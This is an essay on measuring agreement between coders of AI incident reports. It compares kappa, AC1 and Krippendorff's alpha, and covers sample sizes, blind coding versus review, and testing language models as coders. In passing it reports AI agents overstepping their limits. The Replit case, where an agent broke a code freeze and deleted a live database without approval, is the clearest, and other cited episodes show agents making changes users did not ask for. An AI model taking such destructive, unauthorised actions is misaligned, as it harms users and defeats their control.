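*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives the mathematical reason. AC1 subtracts 2 × p × (1 − p) for chance agreement, but this is the probability that two coders who label at random at the same rates will *disagree*. AC1 therefore subtracts less as the labels become more lopsided, which is when chance agreement is most common. In the paper's example, both coders use one label 90% of the time. The lowest possible agreement is then 80%, which occurs when they never choose the rare label for the same report. At that level of agreement, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

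Similarly, in the table with rare misuse, two coders who ignored the reports and entered "misuse" at random 12% of the time would get an AC1 of about 0.73, close to the real coders' 0.75. AC1 rises from 0.66 to 0.75 between the two tables although observed agreement is the same, contrary to the stroke register study's claim that prevalence does not affect AC1.

Gwet also argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias against a "true" value defined by his own model of guessing, so AC1 would naturally come closer to it. I don't count that comparison as evidence for his model, but the model could suit some tasks, such as checking thousands of routine items where most answers are obvious.

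For incident coding, the objections seem stronger. The labels are often lopsided because some events are rarer than others, not because the coders are certain, and policymakers may care most about the rare category. Alpha or kappa should be the main measure, with AC1 as an optional extra. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance and publishing observed agreement and the prevalence of each label alongside it. Choosing in advance prevents a team from calculating all three and reporting whichever is highest.

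Some teams avoid the problem by reporting only observed agreement. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this because lopsided categories can lower kappa. That is true of kappa, but readers then can't tell how much of the agreement was due to chance. The simplest remedy is to publish the table of the two coders' labels. With two categories, the table has four numbers, and readers can use it to calculate whichever measure they prefer.

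### When a coder never uses a category

If both coders label every report as malfunction, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, and the formula for kappa becomes zero divided by zero. *ragR* (2026) notes that kappa is then undefined while AC1 still has a value. That value is 1, the maximum, but it doesn't show whether the coders would recognise misuse, because neither of them labelled any report as misuse.

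If only one of the coders gives every report the same label, kappa is always 0. Suppose Coder B labels all 200 reports as malfunction and Coder A labels 180 that way. They agree on 90%, and chance agreement is also 90%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of posts about AI harms, had several results like this. In one field, its two annotators agreed on 12 of 14 posts, but kappa was 0.000 because one of them had given every post the same label.

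A zero of this kind could mean that Coder B doesn't understand the category, or that the sample had too few cases to tell. Fourteen reports would rarely be enough for a useful result. The team should report that it could not test the category, then look for more examples.

With three or more categories, kappa can be well above 0 even if one coder never used one of the categories, so the team should also check how many times each coder used each category.

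### Ordered scales and multiple codes

The measures described so far count every disagreement equally. That is right for malfunction versus misuse, but not for an ordered field such as severity. Two coders disagree less if they record a minor injury and a serious injury than if they record a minor injury and a death.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance, after multiplying each by a weight:

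weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of weight × observed reports) / (sum of weight × expected reports)

A linear weight is the number of steps between the two labels. A quadratic weight is the square of that number, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. The expected number of reports for each combination of labels is the number of times Coder A used one label, multiplied by the number of times Coder B used the other, divided by the total number of reports.

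Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reproduce a good dataset for trying this. Two neurologists classified 149 patients from Winnipeg on a four-step scale, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same step for 64 patients and were one step apart for another 64, two steps apart for 17 and three steps apart for 4.

| Version of kappa | Observed weighted disagreement | Expected by chance | Result |
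|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 85 | 107.3 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 110 | 177.3 | 0.38 |
| Quadratic | 168 | 353.4 | 0.52 |

The neurologists' judgements are the same in every row, so a team that reports weighted kappa has to name the weights, and should choose them before seeing the results. Linear weights seem a sensible default unless a large disagreement is much worse than several small ones. Alpha can also take account of order. In Krippendorff's example with four coders, it rises from 0.74 to 0.82 if the labels are treated as ranks, and to 0.85 if they are treated as numbers on an evenly spaced scale.

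None of these versions shows that one neurologist was much readier to make the diagnosis than the other. He put 84 patients in the "certain" category, and his colleague put 44 there. The team can find such a difference by comparing each coder's totals, and it usually points to a definition that needs work.

When a codebook allows several causes per incident, treating each possible code as a yes-or-no question and averaging the agreement can overstate how well coders agree, because they get credit for every code that neither of them used. Menzner and Leidner describe annotators who labelled sentences with any of 31 kinds of bias. For one sentence, one annotator chose two kinds and another chose three different ones, yet they agreed on 26 of the 31 questions, or 84%. Adding irrelevant codes to the list would have raised the figure further. Reporting agreement separately for each code that somebody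 used avoids this problem.

### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's verbal labels. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents them alongside a version by the statistician Douglas Altman.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No label |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
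| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' data. Even for those data, the label changes with the weighting, from "fair" without weights to "moderate" with quadratic weights. In the first worked table, the interval from 0.39 to 0.66 runs from "fair" to "substantial".

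The labels are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that analyse video, reports an AC1 of 0.88 for decisions that were mostly "acceptable", and uses Landis and Koch's scale to call its agreement substantial to near-perfect. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply this scale to AC1. On the same scale, the AC1 for the coders who agreed on 4 cases of misuse out of 44 would count as "substantial" agreement.

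Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. By his convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a remark he made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was lower. This is reasonable for correlations, but it gives little reason to expect a count of incidents to become trustworthy at 0.80.

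Reidsma and Carletta also tested whether a kappa of 0.80 is high enough when coded data is used to train software to predict the labels. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels and added coding errors to produce kappa values between 0 and 1. They then trained a neural network on part of the flawed data. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at a very low kappa. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test results looked better than its real performance. In one condition this happened even with kappa above 0.80.

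The kind of disagreement can matter more than the amount. The team should read the reports that coders classified differently and look for a pattern, such as one coder always choosing misuse when a driver was distracted.

Thresholds also don't account for the number of categories. According to the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, merging categories tends to lower kappa if mistakes are equally likely to fall in any category, and to raise it if the categories are ordered and the merged ones are neighbours. So a kappa of 0.70 from a codebook with two causes is not directly comparable with 0.70 from one with 24.

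The level of agreement required should depend on how the codes will be used. If a regulator only wants to know whether malfunctions outnumber misuse, agreement between the coders in the first table may be good enough, since one found 145 malfunctions and the other 135. If the regulator wants to contact the provider in every case of misuse, agreement of 0.67 on that category is poor. The thresholds are still useful as a warning, and a team whose alpha is below 0.67 should probably revise its codebook before continuing.

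### How many reports to code twice

The answer depends on how precise the team needs to be. Rearranging the approximate formula for the standard error gives the number of reports for a 95% interval that extends a distance h on each side of kappa:

n = (1.96 / h)² × Po × (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe)²

With the values from the first table, an interval of ±0.10 needs about 350 reports. Halving it to ±0.05 needs four times as many, or nearly 1,400. The team has to estimate Po and Pe beforehand, and a pilot is the best source for both.

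Other researchers choose a sample size by deciding which two values of kappa they want to tell apart. According to *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, they need to specify the lowest acceptable kappa, the kappa they expect, the share of cases in each category, and the error rates they will tolerate. Published examples vary greatly.

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
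| Tell a kappa of 0.40 from 0.90 | 13 to 66 |
| Estimate a kappa of 0.50 to within 0.20, with categories of 70%, 20% and 10% | 78 |
| Tell a kappa of 0.60 from 0.70, with two equally common categories | 503 |

The smallest numbers come from the stroke register study, the middle one from *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* and the largest from the review of sample sizes. A few dozen reports are enough to show that a codebook isn't hopeless, but too few to distinguish agreement of 0.70 from 0.60. *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* found that the usual significance test for weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases to work properly, depending on the length of the scale, and a precise estimate may need more.

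These totals matter less than the number of reports in the category of interest. If 5% of reports involve misuse, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten misuse reports, and agreement on misuse will depend on those ten. Fields that apply to only some incidents have the same problem. Tang and colleagues enlarged their samples for two such fields, from 9 cases to 29 and from 14 to 34.

When one category is rare, a team can measure agreement efficiently by sampling more heavily from that category and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose Coder A has labelled 1,000 reports, 900 as malfunction and 100 as misuse. The team draws 100 at random from the 900 and takes all 100 labelled misuse. Coder B then labels these 200 reports in a shuffled order, without knowing which group each came from. Each report drawn from the larger group represents nine, so the team multiplies the counts from that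 group by nine before calculating agreement.

| | As sampled | Weighted back |
|---|---|---|
| Both malfunction | 95 | 855 |
| A malfunction, B misuse | 5 | 45 |
| A misuse, B malfunction | 30 | 30 |
| Both misuse | 70 | 70 |
| Observed agreement | 0.825 | 0.925 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Agreement on misuse | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Without the weights, the team would overstate agreement on misuse, because five disagreements in the sample represent 45 in the full collection. The team would also understate observed agreement.

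The weights make those five reports very influential. If Coder B had found three cases of misuse among the supposed malfunctions, agreement on misuse would be 0.71, and if he had found eight, it would be 0.58. The usual formulas for intervals don't allow for this, so the team should estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling within each group. A larger sample from the common category would reduce that uncertainty. A coder who sees misuse often may begin to expect it, which is a reason not to make the rare category half of the sample.

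## How far coders of AI incidents have agreed

People who coded AI incidents independently have usually agreed fairly well on what harm occurred and less well on what caused it. A few studies report almost perfect agreement, but they had small samples, unusually clear categories or a second coder who only checked existing labels.

Three studies report the highest agreement scores between coders. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious faults in Microsoft's service for running language models. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 50 AI failures, 14 of them composites based on anonymised company failures, into six classes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, labelled reported agent failures by root cause and by whether an attacker was involved, then rebuilt them in simulation.

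| Study | Cases compared | Field | Agreement | Was the second coding blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Type of harm | alpha 0.73 | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Failure mode | alpha 0.67 | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Worst-case flag | kappa 0.58 | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 100 | Form of the failure | 79% | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 100 | Cause | 65% | Yes |
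| Tang and colleagues | 100 | Severity | 71% | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 29 | What the agent damaged | 76% | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 100 | Whether anyone resolved it | 92% | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 34 | Who resolved it | 85% | Yes |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 | Open-ended tags | Jaccard index 0.71 | Not stated |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 31 | Root cause | kappa 0.89 | Unclear |
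| Bajaj | 20 | Failure class | 20 of 20, kappa 1.00 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 | Attacker and root cause | 30 of 30 | Apparently not |

These figures are not all directly comparable, because the percentages and the Jaccard index include agreement by chance. The Jaccard index is the number of tags the coders share divided by the number of different tags they used. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also mentions agreement between two human experts, but lists the article about it as forthcoming.

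None of the studies in the table directly measured how far coders agreed on malfunction versus misuse. The closest evidence is their agreement on the fields for causes, attackers and kinds of misuse.

### Which fields are hardest

The coders in Jiao and colleagues' study agreed least on a question about harm that may not have happened. When a report did not confirm that a child had been harmed, the coders flagged a plausible worst case, and two people can read the same facts and still disagree about what is plausible.

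Failure modes came next, and the coders had particular trouble separating violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with rules, and improper use from malicious use. The study classes Snap's My AI chatbot, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, as a violation of norms, and Amazon's retention of children's voice recordings after parents had asked for their deletion as noncompliance. But a product that violates norms about children will often break a rule too, and a coder who knows the rule may choose the second label. To separate improper from malicious use, the coder has to infer what the user wanted, which may not be clear from a short news story.

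Broad groups of failure modes are safer to compare than individual modes, because confusing two modes in the same group doesn't change the group's total. Norm violations (398) and noncompliance (227) together make up 47% of the 1,331 incidents. If 86 of the norm violations were really noncompliance, noncompliance would become the largest failure mode, but deployment failures, the group that contains both, would still have 779 incidents. Improper and malicious use also share a group, with 297 incidents. A separate alpha for the groups would be better evidence of their reliability. Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

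The confusion over improper and malicious use is another reason to record intent in its own field.

Tang and colleagues found cause and severity the hardest of their six fields to code. Two researchers labelled records built around quotations from conversations between developers and coding agents, which is more direct evidence than most news stories provide. But someone reading a conversation can often see that something went wrong without seeing the state of the project that explains it. In the full collection, which a language model labelled, the model gave "cannot determine" as a cause for 27% of episodes.

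Severity is harder to code when a case falls near the boundary between two levels. In one episode, a developer asked for pagination and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. In another, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format and the agent changed the shape of the whole presentation. Both developers got a change they did not want, but the first episode was labeled as wasted effort or lost trust, and the second as easily reversed damage.

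Deciding whether a failure had happened at all was easier. Two annotators checked 200 records for a genuine breakdown between developer and agent, and disagreed on six, which is 97% agreement. About 93% of the records showed a genuine breakdown, so the annotators would have agreed on about 87% by chance, but kappa would still be roughly 0.77.

### What the missing kappas might have been

Tang and colleagues say they left out kappa because lopsided categories can lower it. That reason applies more to resolution, where the conversation leaves the outcome unknown in 91% of episodes, than to cause, where the most common category covers only 36%.

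Kappa can be estimated roughly by assuming that the two researchers used each label about as often as the model did in the full collection. For cause, the estimate also treats each episode as having one label, which is true of 94% of them.

| Field | Observed agreement | Estimated chance agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Whether anyone resolved it | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

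The fields with the lowest and highest percentage agreement in the study may therefore have almost the same agreement beyond chance, so the percentages could easily mislead someone deciding which field to trust.

The same method fails for severity. The model labelled 90.5% of episodes as causing only wasted effort or lost trust. Two people who both used that label so often would agree on at least 81% of records, because each would have used another label on only 9.5%. The two coders agreed on 71%, so at least one of them must have used the other severity labels more often than the model did.

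These estimates also suggest that richer evidence does not always raise agreement. Jiao and colleagues got an alpha of 0.67 on failure modes from public reports, somewhat above the estimated 0.55 for causes in the coding conversations. The codebooks differ, so the comparison is only rough. Coders of news stories may agree partly because they follow the same journalist's account of the cause.

### Why some scores are so high

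The Microsoft engineers had advantages over people who code incidents from news reports. They could read internal post-mortem reports and system logs, and their four categories came with lists of recognisable faults. For example, a bad computing node was an infrastructure failure, and a timeout was a failure of the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Two raters had also tried the draft rules on about a fifth of the incidents and revised the rules.

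When an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that appeared first in its summary. Coders can follow this rule perfectly and still disagree about what caused the fault.

Bajaj also gave the second annotator a fairly easy task. The annotator, an engineer at Meta, received the definitions of the six classes and a description of each incident, but not the court documents and other sources behind it. A simple keyword program, using only the titles and descriptions, assigned the same class as Bajaj to 49 of the 50 incidents. Its keywords were developed on these same incidents, so this is weak evidence about the program, but it suggests that the descriptions strongly hint at the class.

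The annotator considered four of the 20 cases ambiguous but still chose the same labels as the other coder. Two of the four involved invented legal advice or citations. They could have gone under "model drift" because the model made the error, but both coders chose "safety and compliance" because of the legal consequences. The coders did agree, but on a class that mixes causes with consequences, so a regulator could not use the label to determine whether the lawyer or the tool was at fault.

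The samples are also too small to establish near-perfect agreement. If two coders agree on a share p of all cases, the probability that they agree on 20 random cases in a row is p multiplied by itself 20 times:

p²⁰ = 0.05 when p = 0.86

Coders who agree on only 86% of cases would still agree on all 20 cases in a sample of 20 about one time in 20. With the chance agreement of 0.21 that Bajaj reports, 86% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82. That would still be a good result, but the coders would disagree on about one case in seven. For 30 out of 30, the same calculation gives about 90% agreement. The calculation assumes a simple random sample, whereas Bajaj chose the 20 cases to cover five of the classes.

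Ranganathan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, with a wide 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.00. This is slightly inconsistent with their reported agreement of about 90%, or 28 of 31 incidents, which would give a kappa of about 0.83 with their mix of categories. A kappa of 0.89 fits agreement on 29 incidents, or 94%. In a sample this small, one incident changes kappa by about 0.06.

### Blind coding and review

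In a blind second coding, the coder labels the report without knowing the first label. In a review, the reader sees the existing label and decides whether to keep it. A review usually produces more agreement, because several labels can be defensible for the same incident and a reviewer may keep one they wouldn't have chosen.

The Replit deletion, for example, could fit three of Wang and colleagues' root causes: breaking a user's explicit rule, acting on the wrong target, and taking a high-impact action without a check. The agent broke a code freeze and deleted a live database without needing anyone's approval. A reviewer might accept any of the three labels, while two coders working blind could easily choose different ones. Under the codebook's rule, coders choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. This narrows the choice but still requires judgement.

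Their 30 out of 30 appears to come from a review of labels that language models had assigned. One author read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and root cause every time. Agreement was lower when a language model, without seeing the existing labels, relabelled the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm. It matched the root cause in 55 of them (76%, kappa 0.70) and the label for whether there was an attacker in 66 (92%, kappa 0.68). If the author had had a 76% chance of agreeing on each root cause, the probability of 30 matches in a row would have been about 3 in 10,000.

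That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the samples differ and a model may code worse than an author. But the same model had earlier settled disputes over the labels, which could have raised its agreement with them. The blind result is probably the better guide to how a new coder would do.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, the same person labelled incidents blind and then made the final decision, which allows a more direct comparison. The reviewer's blind labels differed from the consensus of several language models in about 900 of 1,200 incidents (a rate of 0.75), but the reviewer overrode that consensus in only 553 final decisions. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' label in at least roughly 350 incidents.

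Some of those changes may have been improvements, if the models had noticed something the reviewer had missed. In other cases, the reviewer may have deferred to a label that looked reasonable. The totals don't show how many changes were of each kind. Anyone who saw only the final decisions would think the reviewer and the models agreed on 54% of incidents, when they had independently agreed on 25%.

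*The Agent Incident Registry* reports no agreement statistic because, as its curators state, its labels did not come from independent annotation. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all 487 records while able to see them. Omitting the statistic was the right decision, since a kappa calculated from such a check would have looked like evidence of reliability. But without one, nobody knows how often a new coder would choose the registry's labels.

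A review can still find errors that a blind coder would repeat. Wang and colleagues had language models compare each incident record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation. They corrected 76 of 253 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one of those, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Two blind coders who read only the headline would probably have agreed on the wrong cause.

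A team with limited time could therefore code a random sample blind and review the rest against the best available sources. It should publish the coders' agreement on the blind sample and, separately, how many labels the review changed.

### CSET's two annotators

The AIID may contain the best unused evidence on agreement between human coders. Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 AIID incidents, then discontinued the work. Two annotators independently classified each incident. Others then reviewed the annotations, and the team checked a random selection before publication.

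The AI Incident Database lists four elements that CSET requires for an incident to count as AI harm: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or issue, a direct link to the behaviour of a system, and a system that is AI. Annotators answered separate questions about these elements and could enter "maybe" when the evidence was unclear. They also recorded the system's autonomy, the number of people injured or killed, and whether somebody had designed the system to do harm.

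The AI Incident Database has separate taxonomy pages for individual annotators, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Nobody seems to have published an agreement figure computed from their labels. Someone could compute one for each field by downloading the database and matching the annotators' labels for each incident. Krippendorff's alpha would suit the task because different pairs of annotators may have coded different incidents. The calculation should keep "maybe" as an answer.

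The analyst would first have to ask CSET whether annotators corrected their separate labels after the review. If they did, the labels would show how well the process resolved disagreements, but not how often annotators first disagreed.

Coders would probably agree well on some of the fields, such as whether the AI was part of a physical machine. Agreement would be harder to reach on whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the harm, but measuring it would be more useful to people who study causes. Even high agreement on that question would not show that coders can reliably distinguish malfunction from misuse, because a system can be directly linked to a harm in either case.

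## Using language models as coders

DISC's codebook has 12 fields, so coding its 9,001 incidents takes more than 100,000 answers. Few teams could pay people to do that once, let alone again whenever a definition changes, so language models now produce the largest sets of coded incidents. A model can misread a rule, as a person can, and may then make the same mistake in every report.

### From codebook to label

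The procedure has six steps:

1. The team gives the model the frozen codebook as its instructions, including the exclusions and borderline examples.
2. It sends the model one incident at a time. In DISC, each packet contains every database record of the incident and the full text of the linked articles.
3. The model returns its labels in a fixed format that software can read, with a quotation and a short reason for each. Software checks that the quotation appears in the source.
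4. The team runs the model several times on the same incidents and records how often the labels change.
5. People code a random sample of incidents that nobody used while writing the prompt. They don't see the model's labels, and the team publishes the agreement for every field.
6. The team records the exact versions of the model and the prompt, and uses the same versions for every incident.

A language model's coding depends heavily on the text it is given. Mengesha and colleagues built a tool that searches incident databases for a particular kind of harm. By default, it gives the model only an incident's title, description and alleged parties, though it can also include up to 4,000 characters from one article. That may be enough to tell whether a car hit somebody, but deciding whether the car's software failed will usually require the articles.

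Giving a model more text can also mislead it. The tool behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), sends a model two separate requests for each incident. In the first, the model summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns the risk categories. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The second request therefore can't recover a harm that the model missed in the first.

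Splitting complicated material into parts also helps improve agreement between models. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) used two models to classify a user's instructions to a coding agent, many of which contained several requests. On a sample of 50 such instructions, kappa between the models was 0.70 when they classified each instruction whole and 0.79 when they classified its parts. Splitting up incident reports that describe several harmful uses might have the same effect.

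Technical faults need their own code. If a request keeps failing, Mengesha and colleagues' tool records "indeterminate", the same code the model gives when the evidence is unclear. Running the request again could fix a technical fault, but the label doesn't show which cases had one.

Freezing the model version is the step teams can most easily overlook. Mylius's tool used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so incidents added in different months could have gone to different models. A rise in one category might then come from a model upgrade. The tracker's team plans to reclassify the whole database when it changes its model and prompts, which would avoid this problem.

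### The MIT pilot

Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test on 10 incidents from the AIID. The team chose one incident from each of the seven domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository and a second from each of the three most common domains.

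Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and classified each incident independently, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels. The team compared those labels with the classifications from eight models: four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

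The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level, which runs from minimal to unacceptable.

| Classification | Ratings per coder | How the models did with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | Several models matched or beat the agreement between the reviewers |
| EU risk level | 10 | Four of the eight models had a kappa below zero |
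| Cause | 30 | Every model comfortably beat the reviewers' agreement |
| Domain | 10 | Most models were close to the reviewers' agreement |
| Subdomain | 10 | Some models fell short, by about one incident |

Four models (Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2) had negative scores on EU risk level, meaning they agreed with the reviewers' final labels less often than expected by chance. Yet Gemma 3 27B was among the three best models on severity, so a model's good result in one field is poor evidence of how well it does in another.

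The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Haiku was also among the best three models on severity, so a model can agree well with people in one run and still give a different answer in the next. Taking the majority rating from several runs reduces this variation, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

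To improve the results on EU risk level, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where the models had disagreed with the reviewers, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. It tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement in all five classifications, but the team tested it on the same 10 incidents it had used to develop the clarifications.

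MIT concludes that model-based classification is a viable way to run the tracker at scale. The pilot shows that the approach is worth pursuing, but not much more. A different result on one incident would change the exact agreement on EU risk level, domain or subdomain by 10 percentage points. The 30 ratings of cause come from only 10 incidents, so they aren't 30 independent tests. Matching a kappa of 0.31 is also weak evidence that a model codes well, because the two people who produced that figure barely agreed.

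The comparison also favours the models. The team compared the two reviewers with each other, but compared the models with the labels the reviewers agreed on after discussion. If two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of incidents. If they then settle every disagreement correctly, their final labels will be right 96% of the time, and a model that is right 80% of the time will match those labels on about 78% of incidents. The model appears to beat the human baseline by about 10 points, although it is no more accurate than either reviewer. Comparing the model with each reviewer's original labels would give 68%, the same as the agreement between the reviewers.

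### How DISC tested its coders

Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 code every incident in DISC and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently code a fixed 10% of them. They compared the two models in three runs. On 100 incidents, Opus 5.5 agreed with a human coder with a kappa of 0.92.

| Field | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Risk type | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Provider | 0.86 to 0.92 |
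| Who was harmed | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Where the harm arose | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Deployer | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Purpose and misuse | None reported |

These scores are high, and they come from far more incidents than MIT's. The last row, though, is a serious gap for anyone using DISC to study misuse. The models coded every incident as within purpose, misuse or unclear, but Allmendinger and colleagues list no agreement score for that field. The 0.92 combines several labels, so it can't replace the missing score. Purpose is probably harder to code than risk type, because the coder has to decide what a system is evidently for, so its reliability could easily be lower.

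The codebook and data are public, so two people could easily test the field by coding purpose and misuse for a few hundred randomly chosen incidents without seeing the published labels. Until someone does this, the risk type is a safer way to count misuse, even though it covers a different set of cases.

The score for the deployer field was 0.66 in one run and 0.84 in another, so a team that ran its models only once could have reported either. The field also matters for coding misuse, because the coder has to record whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible.

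### The test by Mengesha and colleagues

Mengesha and colleagues treated the model as one more rater, which avoids unfairly comparing it with labels that people agreed on after discussion. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is small and now old. They tested it on incidents of injury or damage involving autonomous vehicles and on incidents of self-harm involving chatbots. For each incident, the raters answered true, false or indeterminate to whether it concerned the right subject and whether the harm in question had occurred. Three people rated the vehicle incidents and four rated the chatbot incidents.

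| Topic | Decision | Average kappa between people | Average kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles | Harm occurred | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles | Both true | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | Harm occurred | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots | Both true | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did better than people on the combined decision for both topics, but worse on three of the four decisions that go into it. This is possible because the combined decision has only two answers. If one rater enters "false" and another "indeterminate", they disagree about the subject but agree that the incident isn't a full match. The prompt told the model to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt, so it may have had many disagreements of this kind. They don't matter to a team that only wants a list of matching incidents,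 but the 0.51 is relevant if the team wants to know whether a vehicle caused an injury.

One of the four people who rated the chatbot incidents agreed with the model perfectly on full matches, which no other pair of raters did. Mengesha and colleagues suspect label leakage: this person may have seen the model's answers while rating. A single shared spreadsheet can cause such a leak. If the model's average agreement of 0.81 with the human raters includes that pair, its average with the other three is about 0.75. That is still above the 0.68 between people, so a leak would not change the direction of the result.

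They describe the exercise as a sanity check because it involved one run of one model and very few pairs of raters. For a stronger test, they recommend at least a second run, a second model and five raters per topic.

The tool also estimates how many people each incident harmed. Its biggest mistake was in these estimates, so checking agreement on matches would not have caught it. For chatbots and self-harm, it put the total from the AIID at two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The researchers read the 12 matches for 2025 and found that nearly all of the increase came from two records that summarised a general problem. One was a company's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A person should therefore read any record that changes the total a lot, as well as the random sample.

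### Tuning the prompt on one sample and testing it on another

A team will usually revise its prompt after seeing the model's first mistakes. That is good practice, but the incidents it used to find those mistakes are no longer a fair test of the revised prompt.

de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, had GPT-5 decide which AIID incidents had happened at work and which job tasks they involved. For each question, they compared the model's labels with labels that two researchers had agreed on for 100 random incidents. They then looked for the causes of the model's errors, revised the prompt and ran it again on the same 100.

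| Question | Kappa between the two researchers | Model, first prompt | Model, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the incident happen at work? | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Which tasks did it involve? | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Some of this improvement is surely real. The model had been choosing plausible tasks from the wrong industry, so the revised prompt required both the task and the industry to match, which should help with any incident. But other changes may help only with the reports that led to them. Suppose a model makes 12 mistakes on 100 incidents, and the team writes an instruction to correct each mistake. If six instructions express general rules and the other six each describe an oddity of one article, the model could get all 100 right and still make about six mistakes on the next 100.

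Another weakness of the 0.97 figure is that, for job tasks, the researchers reviewed the model's answers instead of coding the incidents blind, which usually raises agreement.

Trying several prompts on a small sample creates a similar problem, even if nobody studies the errors. Suppose a team tests six prompts on 10 incidents, and each prompt would be right 60% of the time in the long run. If the results were independent, there would be a two in three chance that at least one prompt got eight or more right. In practice the chance would be smaller, because a model tends to make the same mistakes on the same incidents whichever prompt it is given, but the winning prompt would still tend to look better than it is. This applies to MIT's revised prompts, and MIT's team plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker's performance.

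To keep tuning and test data separate, the team should divide the human-coded incidents at random before anyone writes a prompt. With 300 incidents, it could use 100 for tuning and reserve 200 for the test. All reports of one event should go into the same group, and the prompt shouldn't include examples from the test group. If the team changes the prompt after a disappointing test result, those 200 incidents become tuning data, and the team needs a fresh sample to test the new prompt.

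Leith followed this approach when classifying the instructions to a coding agent. He gave the same codebook to Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used their disagreements to find unclear boundaries between categories, and rewrote the definitions. This took several rounds. He then excluded the 166 instructions he had viewed during this process and calculated agreement on the remaining 512. Kappa between the two models was 0.81.

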